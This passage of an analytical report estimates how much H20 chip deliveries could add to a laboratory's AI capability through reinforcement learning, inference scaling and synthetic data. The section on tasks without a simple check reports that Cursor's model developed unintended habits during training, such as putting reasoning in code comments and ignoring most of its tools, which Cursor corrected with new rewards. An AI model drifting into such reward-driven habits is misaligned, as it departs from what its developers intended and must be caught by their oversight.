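Of these tests, ByteDance's *TensorHub* experiment most closely resembles delivering new chips to a different site. Ye and colleagues put 16 training chips in one datacentre and eight rollout chips in another, with a 200-gigabit network connection for each server. The rollout chips were "inference-optimized" Nvidia Hopper chips, a description that fits the H20. The model had 9 billion weights, and each copy occupied two chips.

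With the older method, all four copies fetched the new weights separately across the slow link, and every rollout chip waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, only the first copy fetched them from the other datacentre, which took 2.5 seconds. The other three then fetched them from the first over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. A full training step fell from 68 to 60 seconds, so nearly all the time saved on waiting went towards shortening the step. The amount of data sent between datacentres no longer grows with the number of rollout chips, which should matter much more with thousands of chips than with eight.

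A run can also send less data to its rollout chips. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team as *ROLLART*, found that more than 95% of a model's weights did not change at all in an RL update. The paper attributes this to the small updates that RL algorithms make. Its system sends only the changes, and each rollout chip adds them to the weights it already has.

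For a model with 32 billion weights, sending only the changed weights cut the transfer time from 96 to 21 seconds at 200 gigabits per second, and from 584 to 89 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. The advantage disappears if more than about a fifth of the weights change, because the system also has to send the position of each change. A newly installed chip would need one full copy of the model before it could use this method.

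### Joining a run that has already started

Whether chips can join partway through a run depends mostly on software. Many RL systems send out weights with NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, which Ye and colleagues say needs a fixed list of participants. Adding a machine means setting up the group of participants again, and one failure can crash the whole run. In TensorHub, a central server tracks which chips have the current weights, and a new chip copies them directly from one of those chips. In a test with a 260-billion-weight model and up to 24 chips joining and leaving, each chip waited about 1.5 seconds for its weights, regardless of how many others had joined.

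ByteDance uses TensorHub in production, partly because it has many spare chips that other jobs can reclaim at any moment. Ye and colleagues also write that companies often buy and install chips in batches, so the chips best suited to inference may not be in the trainer's datacentre. This is relevant to export controls because a large Chinese laboratory has already had to solve much of the problem that a new batch of H20s would pose.

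*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates rollouts on machines that a cloud provider can take back without warning. At the start of each step, the training cluster generates rollouts itself for a short time while these machines receive the weights. It then passes them its unfinished rollouts and starts training. The system collects each token as the machines generate it, so if the provider takes a machine back, another can continue from the text so far. On H100s, with models of 8 to 32 billion weights, training throughput was 1.51 to 1.97 times that of the training cluster alone, and the number of tokens trained per dollar was 28 to 49% higher.

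Wu and colleagues note that these machines are often scattered across a datacentre, with a few free chips in each of many servers. A laboratory could likewise use H20s installed wherever it has space and power.

A laboratory may also have spare capacity in the chips that serve its users. In *ROSE*, Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s and found that the chips used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. Companies install enough chips for the busiest moments, so many are underused the rest of the time. ROSE keeps a second model on these chips and generates rollouts whenever users' requests leave enough time. If traffic surges, it immediately takes memory back from the rollouts and moves the rollouts to other chips.

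ROSE increased training throughput by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, and the service still met its response-time targets. But the comparison systems had only their own 16 or 48 chips, while ROSE could borrow up to 16 or 64 more, so most of the gain came from the extra chips. A delivery of new chips might also add less than its size suggests if a laboratory already runs rollouts on its serving chips at quiet times, because it has already made some of the easiest gains.

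The US company Prime Intellect tried a much looser arrangement in 2025. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own chips and returned them over the internet. The company had to check that contributors had used the right model, which a laboratory with its own datacentres doesn't need to do. INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200s. RL over the public internet is therefore possible, but there is little evidence that it is a good way to train a frontier model.

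### A more sceptical estimate

Verma estimates that using separate chips for rollouts and training saves 25 to 50% of the time per step, which makes RL at most twice as fast. Verma argues that the usual claim of a three- to fivefold speed-up is exaggerated.

Running generation and training at the same time, instead of in turn, can save at most the time the shorter job takes. If each takes ten minutes, overlapping them cuts the total from 20 minutes to ten, or by 50%. If generation takes 15 minutes and training takes five, overlapping them cuts the total from 20 minutes to 15, or by 25%.

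Verma used one or a few chips and rollouts of about 12 seconds, and calculated the saving from separate component timings instead of measuring a complete run. But larger tests give similar numbers. On 128 H800s, Gao and colleagues found that overlapping the two jobs raised throughput by 31 to 47%, cutting the time per step by 24 to 32%.

Verma also calls the time needed to send weights negligible, at 0.019 seconds for 27 GB. This is much less convincing for chips at another site, because it implies a speed of 1.4 TB per second, more than the links between H100s in one server can carry, let alone a connection between datacentres.

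The limit of two applies when a laboratory rearranges the chips it already has. Adding new chips can also shorten generation itself. In the example with 15 minutes of generation and five of training, new chips could finish generation in five minutes while the old chips train. Each step would then take five minutes instead of 20, a fourfold speed-up, but the new chips would need to generate rollouts three times as fast as the old ones did. More chips also do little to speed up the single longest rollout, so the laboratory would probably need asynchronous training to get the full benefit.

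### What has to stay together

The trainer still needs a tightly coupled cluster, as in pretraining. Yan and colleagues' planning software assigns the trainer the chips with the fastest connections.

The chips that share one copy of a large model also have to be close together. They exchange intermediate results many times for every token, so a slow link would delay the model's output. Ye and colleagues used eight chips per copy for their 260-billion-weight model and 16 for a simulated trillion-weight model.

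An eight-chip H20 server has 768 GB of memory, which is too little for a trillion weights at one byte each. Two servers have 1,536 GB, which can hold the weights and about 500 GB of key-value caches. The laboratory with 30,000 H20s could therefore divide them into 1,875 pairs of servers, with a fast link inside each pair and ordinary connections between pairs. Each pair could start generating rollouts as soon as it had power and a copy of the weights, without waiting for the others.

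This works only if the laboratory already has a suitable trainer. If it has no H800s or similar chips, some of the H20s have to do the training. Based on Yan and colleagues' per-token figures, 61 of every 88 H20s would train, or about 21,000 of the 30,000. Building a tightly coupled cluster of that size would use up much of the time the laboratory hoped to save by choosing RL over pretraining. It could start sooner with many smaller RL runs, each with its own trainer, but each model would then improve more slowly.

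## How much capability does more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

With enough H20s to generate its rollouts, the laboratory with 1,000 H800s could do up to 4.7 times as much RL in the same time, but its model wouldn't solve 4.7 times as many problems. RL usually brings large gains up to some point and much smaller ones after that, so the value of the extra compute depends on how far a run has already progressed. It also depends on how good the base model is.

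### The ScaleRL curve

The largest public set of measurements comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments using Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than the H800. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of the training data. At regular intervals during training, their 8-billion-weight model attempted each problem 16 times, and they recorded the share of correct attempts (the pass rate). They then combined the training choices that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

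They found that this formula fits the results well:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

- C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the available gain (A − R₀).
- B is the steepness. A higher B means that most of the gain comes within a narrower range of compute around the midpoint.

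If B is 1, the model has made C ÷ (C + M) of the available gain. That is 50% at the midpoint, 82% (4.7 ÷ 5.7) with 4.7 times as much compute, and 96% after another 4.7-fold increase. The table also shows a steepness of 1.7, the value for the 100,000-hour run.

| RL compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of gain if B = 1 | Share of gain if B = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 18% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
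| 4.7 | 82% | 93% |
| 22 | 96% | 99.5% |

The 100,000-hour run reached its midpoint at about 10,900 hours and had a ceiling of 64.5%. According to the formula, it had made 93% of its available gain after 50,000 hours and 98% by the end, so the second half raised the pass rate by three percentage points at most. In a run that mixed mathematics and coding problems, the curve for coding was more gradual, with a steepness of 1.09.

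A delivery of chips would therefore be worth much more near the start of such a run than near the end. If a laboratory had planned to continue the run anyway, 4.7 times the throughput would get it to the same final score in about a fifth of the time.

Extra compute can also make it worthwhile to use settings that raise the ceiling but slow early learning. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write much longer answers, the ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 hours to 11,300. Larger batches had nearly the same effect. A laboratory short of chips might reasonably reject both settings and adopt them after new chips arrive.

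The forecasts were accurate as far as Khatri and colleagues could check them. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run accurately predicted the results of the next 50,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These tests covered 2-fold and 2.8-fold increases in compute, so a forecast for a 4.7-fold increase goes beyond them. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results are easier to predict than performance on new kinds of task.

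### A curve or a straight line?

Some researchers use a simpler formula, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling of compute then adds the same number of points, with no ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the original compute.

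Up to step 200, the formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Extrapolation to about twice the compute was reliable on mathematics, but much less so on coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues write that the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute most RL runs use, although one of their own two runs began to flatten.

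These results are compatible because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight on a logarithmic scale. If B is 1 and compute grows 4.7-fold from the midpoint, the curve reaches 82% of the available gain, while a straight line with the curve's midpoint slope reaches 89%. After another 4.7-fold increase, the curve reaches 96% and the line reaches 127%, which is impossible. The choice of formula therefore makes a modest difference for one delivery, but a very large one for a laboratory that expects its RL compute to grow twentyfold.

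It is hard to know where frontier models are on such a curve. Khatri and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems, so it may have come close to its ceiling unusually early. *DeepSearch* (2025), which tested models with 1.5 billion weights, also found that training for longer brought only marginal gains, and that searching possible solutions more systematically used compute better. However, Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 kept improving at coding throughout its twentyfold increase in RL, with the largest gains on hard tasks. Cursor trains a commercial model, so its result is probably more relevant to a large Chinese laboratory, but it published far less detail.

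### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the base model limits what RL can achieve, however many chips are added. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the RL-trained model always solves a problem that the base model solves once in 100 tries, RL has made an existing ability reliable. RL may have added a new ability if the base model never solves the problem.

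In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions across several model families. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

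Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the competition problems it solved least often, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They concluded that RL had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but less likely to find some others. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

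One reply is that these RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. This training produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Yue and colleagues also suggested that more RL, and tasks with many turns, might change their result.

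Cursor trained Composer 2 on long programming tasks, starting from a base model with about a trillion weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that the model's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning, with no trade-off between them.

Work from the second half of 2026 supports both sides:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short RL runs mostly taught the model to format its answers, though longer training also improved its reasoning modestly.
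- Verma found that RL raised a 14-billion-weight model's success with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its success with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on many mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, mathematics RL raised success with one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.
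- In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that RL can produce a large gain by changing only a small share of a model's tokens. They had a 4-billion-weight base model answer 120 competition problems, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they used the RL-trained model's token. This happened for about 4% of tokens. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost as high as the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

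The altered answers were about twice as long as the base model's, because a few changed tokens led the model to reason at greater length. According to Epoch AI, RL doesn't seem to help a model do more steps of work per token, so solving harder tasks often requires longer outputs. Some of the gain from RL therefore requires more compute at inference.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the gain from more RL compute depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, RL can make it do so more often. If it can do every step but almost never combines them, RL may or may not succeed. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's tests with three small models, some had mastered every step but learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked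 examples was enough for them to start learning from RL.

This fits most of the evidence above. It also suggests that improving reliability alone can matter a great deal for agents. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one attempt in a million. At 90% per step, it will finish 12% of attempts, and at 99% it will finish 82%. RL that only made familiar steps more reliable would therefore still let the model finish tasks that its base model would almost never finish.

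The base model therefore limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, but probably less than the early pass@k results suggested. A customer who gets only one answer benefits from a higher single-attempt success rate, even if the base model could have found the answer in 1,000 tries.

### Why a stronger base model raises the ceiling

In RL, a model learns from a task only when some rollouts score better than others. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% if it succeeds 1% of the time, and to 1.6% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A better base model has fewer problems that it almost never solves, so it can learn from more of the same tasks.

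More chips can make up for some of this. With 256 attempts instead of 16, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success. H20s are well suited to this because the extra work is nearly all generation. But it takes 16 times as much generation, and it doesn't help with problems the model can't solve at all. Hints may take less compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher gives the model a little help on selected problems at the edge of its ability, so that some attempts succeed. This improved success with 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary RL did.

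The starting model made a large difference in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Scout, which uses 17 billion weights for each token, had a ceiling of 71%, compared with 61 to 64.5% for the 8-billion-weight model. It surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The uncertainty in each ceiling is about two percentage points.

The gain from more RL compute depends on the amount of pretraining data as well as on model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used the same chess setup to compare models after different amounts of pretraining. Models that were better at predicting held-out games scored higher after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and the amount of data mattered more than the number of weights.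 The same pattern appeared in 14 versions of a 1-billion-weight language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

Cursor found something similar with a 30-billion-parameter model. It gave three copies different amounts of further pretraining on code, then the same RL. The copies that predicted code better earned higher rewards.

A laboratory therefore shouldn't put all its compute into RL indefinitely. For a chess model with 680 million weights, the researchers estimated that the best share for RL was only 28%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, also gives pretraining the largest share. In its model, the best RL share first rises with the budget, as it did in the chess experiments, and then falls. Neither study's model is similar enough to a frontier model for its percentages to guide how a laboratory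 divides its compute.

Developers seem to return to pretraining eventually. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, but is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pretraining. Returning to pretraining is mostly not an option for a laboratory that can add only H20s.

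### How large RL budgets have become

RL took a tiny share of training compute until 2025. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, of which 5,000 went to post-training. The RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model, took about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours.

| Model | Compute after pretraining | Compared with pretraining |
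|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 5,000 H800-hours, all post-training | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | About 100,000 H800-hours of RL | 3.75% |
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | More than 10 times as much RL as o1 | Not disclosed |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 | Over 100%, counting all post-training |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because Cursor doesn't give the size of the base model, and post-training can more easily exceed pretraining when the base model is small. Most frontier laboratories publish no such ratio, but Khatri and colleagues mention that the jump in RL compute from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 was similar to the one from o1 to o3.

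RL compute could grow quickly without adding much to total training compute while it was a small share of that total. For a model like R1-Zero, ten times as much RL would have raised the total by only about a third. For a model that already spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining, the same increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Epoch AI used this reasoning in 2025 to estimate that such rapid growth would soon have to slow.

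By the earlier estimate, the laboratory with 30,000 H20s and no other chips has the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,000 H800s. In a month, these could supply 3.6 to 5 million H800-hours of RL, or 36 to 50 times the RL budget of R1-Zero. In early 2025, such a delivery would have greatly increased almost any laboratory's RL compute.

Now suppose the laboratory has already used 3 million H800-hours for RL, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A month on the new chips would bring the total to 2.2 to 2.7 times that. If the model was at the midpoint of a curve with a steepness of 1, it would rise from 50% to about 70% of the available gain. The gain could easily be smaller, since the laboratory would probably have to divide the chips among several runs, and H20s might suit its larger models less well. It could also be larger if the laboratory used the compute for longer rollouts or larger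 batches that raised the ceiling.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that RL gets very little information from each unit of compute. A model in RL may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score, while in pretraining it gets a correction for every token.

In pretraining, if a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, seeing that token provides two bits of information, so a text of 10,000 such tokens provides 20,000 bits. An RL rollout of 10,000 tokens that ends in a pass or a fail provides at most one bit, when the model has an even chance of passing. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. RL also takes slightly more compute per token, because the model has to generate the text before training on it. On these assumptions, pretraining provides more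 than 20,000 times as much information as RL for the same compute.

Models learn less per token from reinforcement learning (RL) as tasks get longer. An agent that gets one score after a million tokens learns a hundredth as much per token as one that gets a score after 10,000. Much of RL's commercial value now comes from longer tasks, so a laboratory might need many more chips just to keep improving at its previous pace. Scoring parts of a task separately would help, if the laboratory can find a reliable way to do it.

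But bits of information are a poor measure of usefulness. Most of what a model learns from another page of text has no bearing on whether it can fix a bug, whereas the score for a bug fix directly measures whether it did. Zhang and colleagues' result also suggests that RL may not need to convey much information, because changing a small share of a model's choices can nearly double its success rate. Ord's argument is most convincing for knowledge that the base model lacks. RL would be an extremely slow way to teach a model chemistry, but it could be a fast way to teach it to use the chemistry it already knows.

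### Tasks without a simple check

Nearly all the measurements above come from mathematics, code and games, where software can check the answer. In 2025, Patel and Kourabi expected RL to advance first in such areas and the resulting agents to move on to wider work, such as fully automating remote office jobs. It is much less certain whether the gains spread to new tasks without RL on those tasks.

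Cheng and colleagues tested this with a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. RL on the same mathematics problems made both models better at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks, including tests of knowledge, planning and general ability. Adding coding problems made the Qwen model better at coding but didn't improve it on every other task. Some scores fell below those of the original models.

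Their explanation is that RL strengthens whatever strategies work on the training tasks. In a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question after RL, down from 3.24. The model improves at other tasks that need the favoured approaches and gets worse at tasks that need approaches RL has made less likely. A laboratory that used newly delivered chips for a large RL run on mathematics might therefore get a model that is much better at mathematics and about the same, or slightly worse, at writing reports.

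A lab can also apply RL directly to less checkable tasks if it has a good enough grader for them. Cursor partly did this with Composer 2. It rewarded the model for code that was correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice, and added further rewards for coding style and communication. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and occasionally added new rewards to correct them. This work requires people who can recognise a bad habit and describe it to a grader, so more chips alone are not enough.

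## What can new chips add without further training?

A laboratory can also leave its model unchanged and use the new chips to run it for longer, which researchers call inference-time scaling. In the simplest form, the model reasons for longer before answering. The model can also attempt the same question many times, after which a vote or a checker picks one answer. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), repeated independent attempts are the most common form. An agent can work for more turns, running code and correcting its mistakes, or several agents can work in parallel.

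### When do more attempts help?

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Here p is the success rate on a single problem, which can be very different from a model's average score on a test. If a model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, it will score 10% however many attempts it makes.

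The formula also counts correct attempts that nobody has identified. Tests will find the one bug fix in ten that works, but a user with ten answers to a medical question still has to work out which one is right.

Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. The table shows how often a majority vote is right when there are only two possible answers.

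| Number of votes | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More votes make the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it's right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the chance of any other answer winning shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

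A model that is right only 30% of the time can still get the right answer by majority vote if its wrong answers are all different. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also left far fewer problems that the models usually got wrong, so voting was about as useful on mathematics with reasoning on as with it off. Giving more weight to confident answers wasn't reliably better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test that Althoubi tried.

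On hard questions, voting over repeated attempts can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer many of the questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave 198 graduate-level science questions to two small models without special reasoning training. A vote over 64 attempts raised their average accuracy from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. Voting can also hurt stronger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4%, against 78.5% for a single ordinary run, because the runs misread the videos in the same ways.

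### How far do scores rise?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how models perform with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model could keep submitting new answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

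| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

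The two software benchmarks already had large limits, and the researchers less than doubled them, so small gains there are unsurprising. The HealthBench result is more informative because using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems.

A run also counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so achieving these scores in practice would require someone who can recognise a correct answer. In half the runs, the model was told whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it.

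McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt. This is a slight disadvantage for H20s, because long agent runs often involve a lot of prefill, which H20s do slowly.

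The gains are larger in cybersecurity, where an agent can test whether its attack works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the token limit was raised 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and found no plateau.

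*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), however, reports sharply diminishing returns on a similar measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benefit of a chip delivery therefore depends heavily on the tasks, and could be large for finding software vulnerabilities but close to zero for answering medical questions.

### Trading inference for training

A weaker model with more inference can sometimes match a stronger one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another's compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated 10 to 100 times as much.

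The main example in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis suggests a somewhat lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models in the lower training band used 1.6 million tokens and models in the higher band used 111,000, a ratio of 14. The compute ratio is probably lower still, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and need less computation per token.

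If the true figure is between 14 and 25, doubling the inference on each question helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 1.6 to 1.8. Chips that are poor at training can therefore still provide a useful gain, but extra inference can replace training only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training scored higher at every level of inference, and scores eventually stopped rising with more tokens. The benefit also depends on the task. The larger of two OpenAI models gained five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

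Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule for dividing compute between training and inference. If β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, a given level of performance takes the least total compute when training gets α ÷ (α + β) of it. For example, if ten times more training compute cuts inference compute 25-fold, β is 1 and α is about 1.4, so training should get about 58%. A laboratory that can only add H20s can't easily follow this rule, and will probably use more inference than it would with a free choice of chips.

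### Better answers or more answers

Extra inference can produce a better answer to one hard problem or ordinary answers for more people. A delivery of chips mostly helps with serving more people, because even a very long attempt at one problem needs few chips.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H20 server generated 4,670 tokens per second with DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model. At that rate, 50 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's comparison, is about three hours of the server's total output. Almost any serious laboratory could already use that much computing on each of its most important problems, and with more chips it could do so on thousands of problems at once.

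Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, similarly argued that H20s would let Chinese companies serve more users and run more agents at once, but would not necessarily give them more advanced models.

Measurements from the Chinese company Ant Group show how many users this could mean. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and offered three levels of service:

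| Service level | Responses at once, per chip | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 12 | 423 | 35 |

These figures cover only the chips that generate text. Ant Group used an equal number of H20s to process the prompts. If the laboratory with 30,000 H20s split its chips the same way, 15,000 would generate text. They could generate 720,000 responses at once at the slowest level, or 180,000 at the fastest.

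If the laboratory made ten attempts at every question and returned the best one, it could serve only 72,000 users at once at the slowest level. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes more generally that fewer copies of a model will run at once if the model relies on more inference.

Running more AI research agents could still speed up research if the work divides well among them. Somala argues that a laboratory with more inference capacity could have more agents exploring ideas in parallel. But the experiments those agents propose often need training compute, and H20 chips are poorly suited to training.

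### Freeing stronger chips

A laboratory that serves its users on H800s can move that work to H20s and use the H800s for training. Somala similarly says that companies can run existing models on China's older and scattered chips while keeping their best chips for developing new ones.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figures for running its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Each chip generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second, or reads 4,026 tokens per second when it can't reuse earlier work. Ant Group's H20s each generated up to 714 tokens per second and read about 2,060. By this comparison, replacing one H800 takes about 2.6 H20s for generating text and about two for reading it.

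The H20 compares less favourably with the H100, which has the same processing power as the H800 but faster links. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens and 52,300 input tokens per second for each eight-chip H100 server. Ant Group's H20 servers reached 5,700 and 16,500, so replacing one H100 would take three or four H20s. The tests used different software and prompt lengths, so two to four H20s per stronger chip is only a rough range.

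Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 H800s, of which 400 serve users and 600 train models. Moving the users to H20s would take 800 to 1,600 H20s and free the 400 H800s for training, which would raise training capacity by two-thirds. If the same H20s were used for training instead, they would add only as much capacity as about 90 to 180 H800s, because an H20 trains at about 11% of an H800's speed. Moving users to H20s therefore adds much more training capacity, as long as there are H800s to free.

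A laboratory with 30,000 new H20s could in principle free 7,500 to 15,000 H800s, but few laboratories would have that many H800s serving users. If the freed chips are in small groups in different cities, the laboratory also can't use them as one tightly coupled cluster. Users with very long prompts might notice slower responses, because H20s are slow at prefill. In the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 32 H20s took 44 seconds to read a million-token prompt.

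### Making training data

Spare inference capacity can also produce synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another learns from. For example, a model attempts programming problems many times, software keeps only the solutions that pass the tests, and the laboratory trains its next model on those. The next model can then learn to solve problems in one attempt that took the first model ten.

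Suppose the laboratory uses 3,000 of its 30,000 H20s for this at night and at other quiet times, for a total of 24 hours per chip. At Ant Group's rates, they would generate about 93 billion tokens. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and 10% succeed, this gives more than 900,000 correct solutions. The number might be lower, because chips generate tokens more slowly as responses get longer.

Somala describes a loop in which reasoning models write data that improves base models, and developers then turn those base models into better reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place, partly because the cost of running a standard set of AI tests has fallen about 73-fold per year. But public data doesn't show whether laboratories are running one.

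Without a good checker, synthetic data has the same weakness as voting. A laboratory that kept the most common answer to each question would train its next model on the mistakes the first model made most consistently. It is also unclear how well models learn from each other's outputs. Epoch AI notes that models trained heavily to imitate others seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

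### How immediate is the gain?

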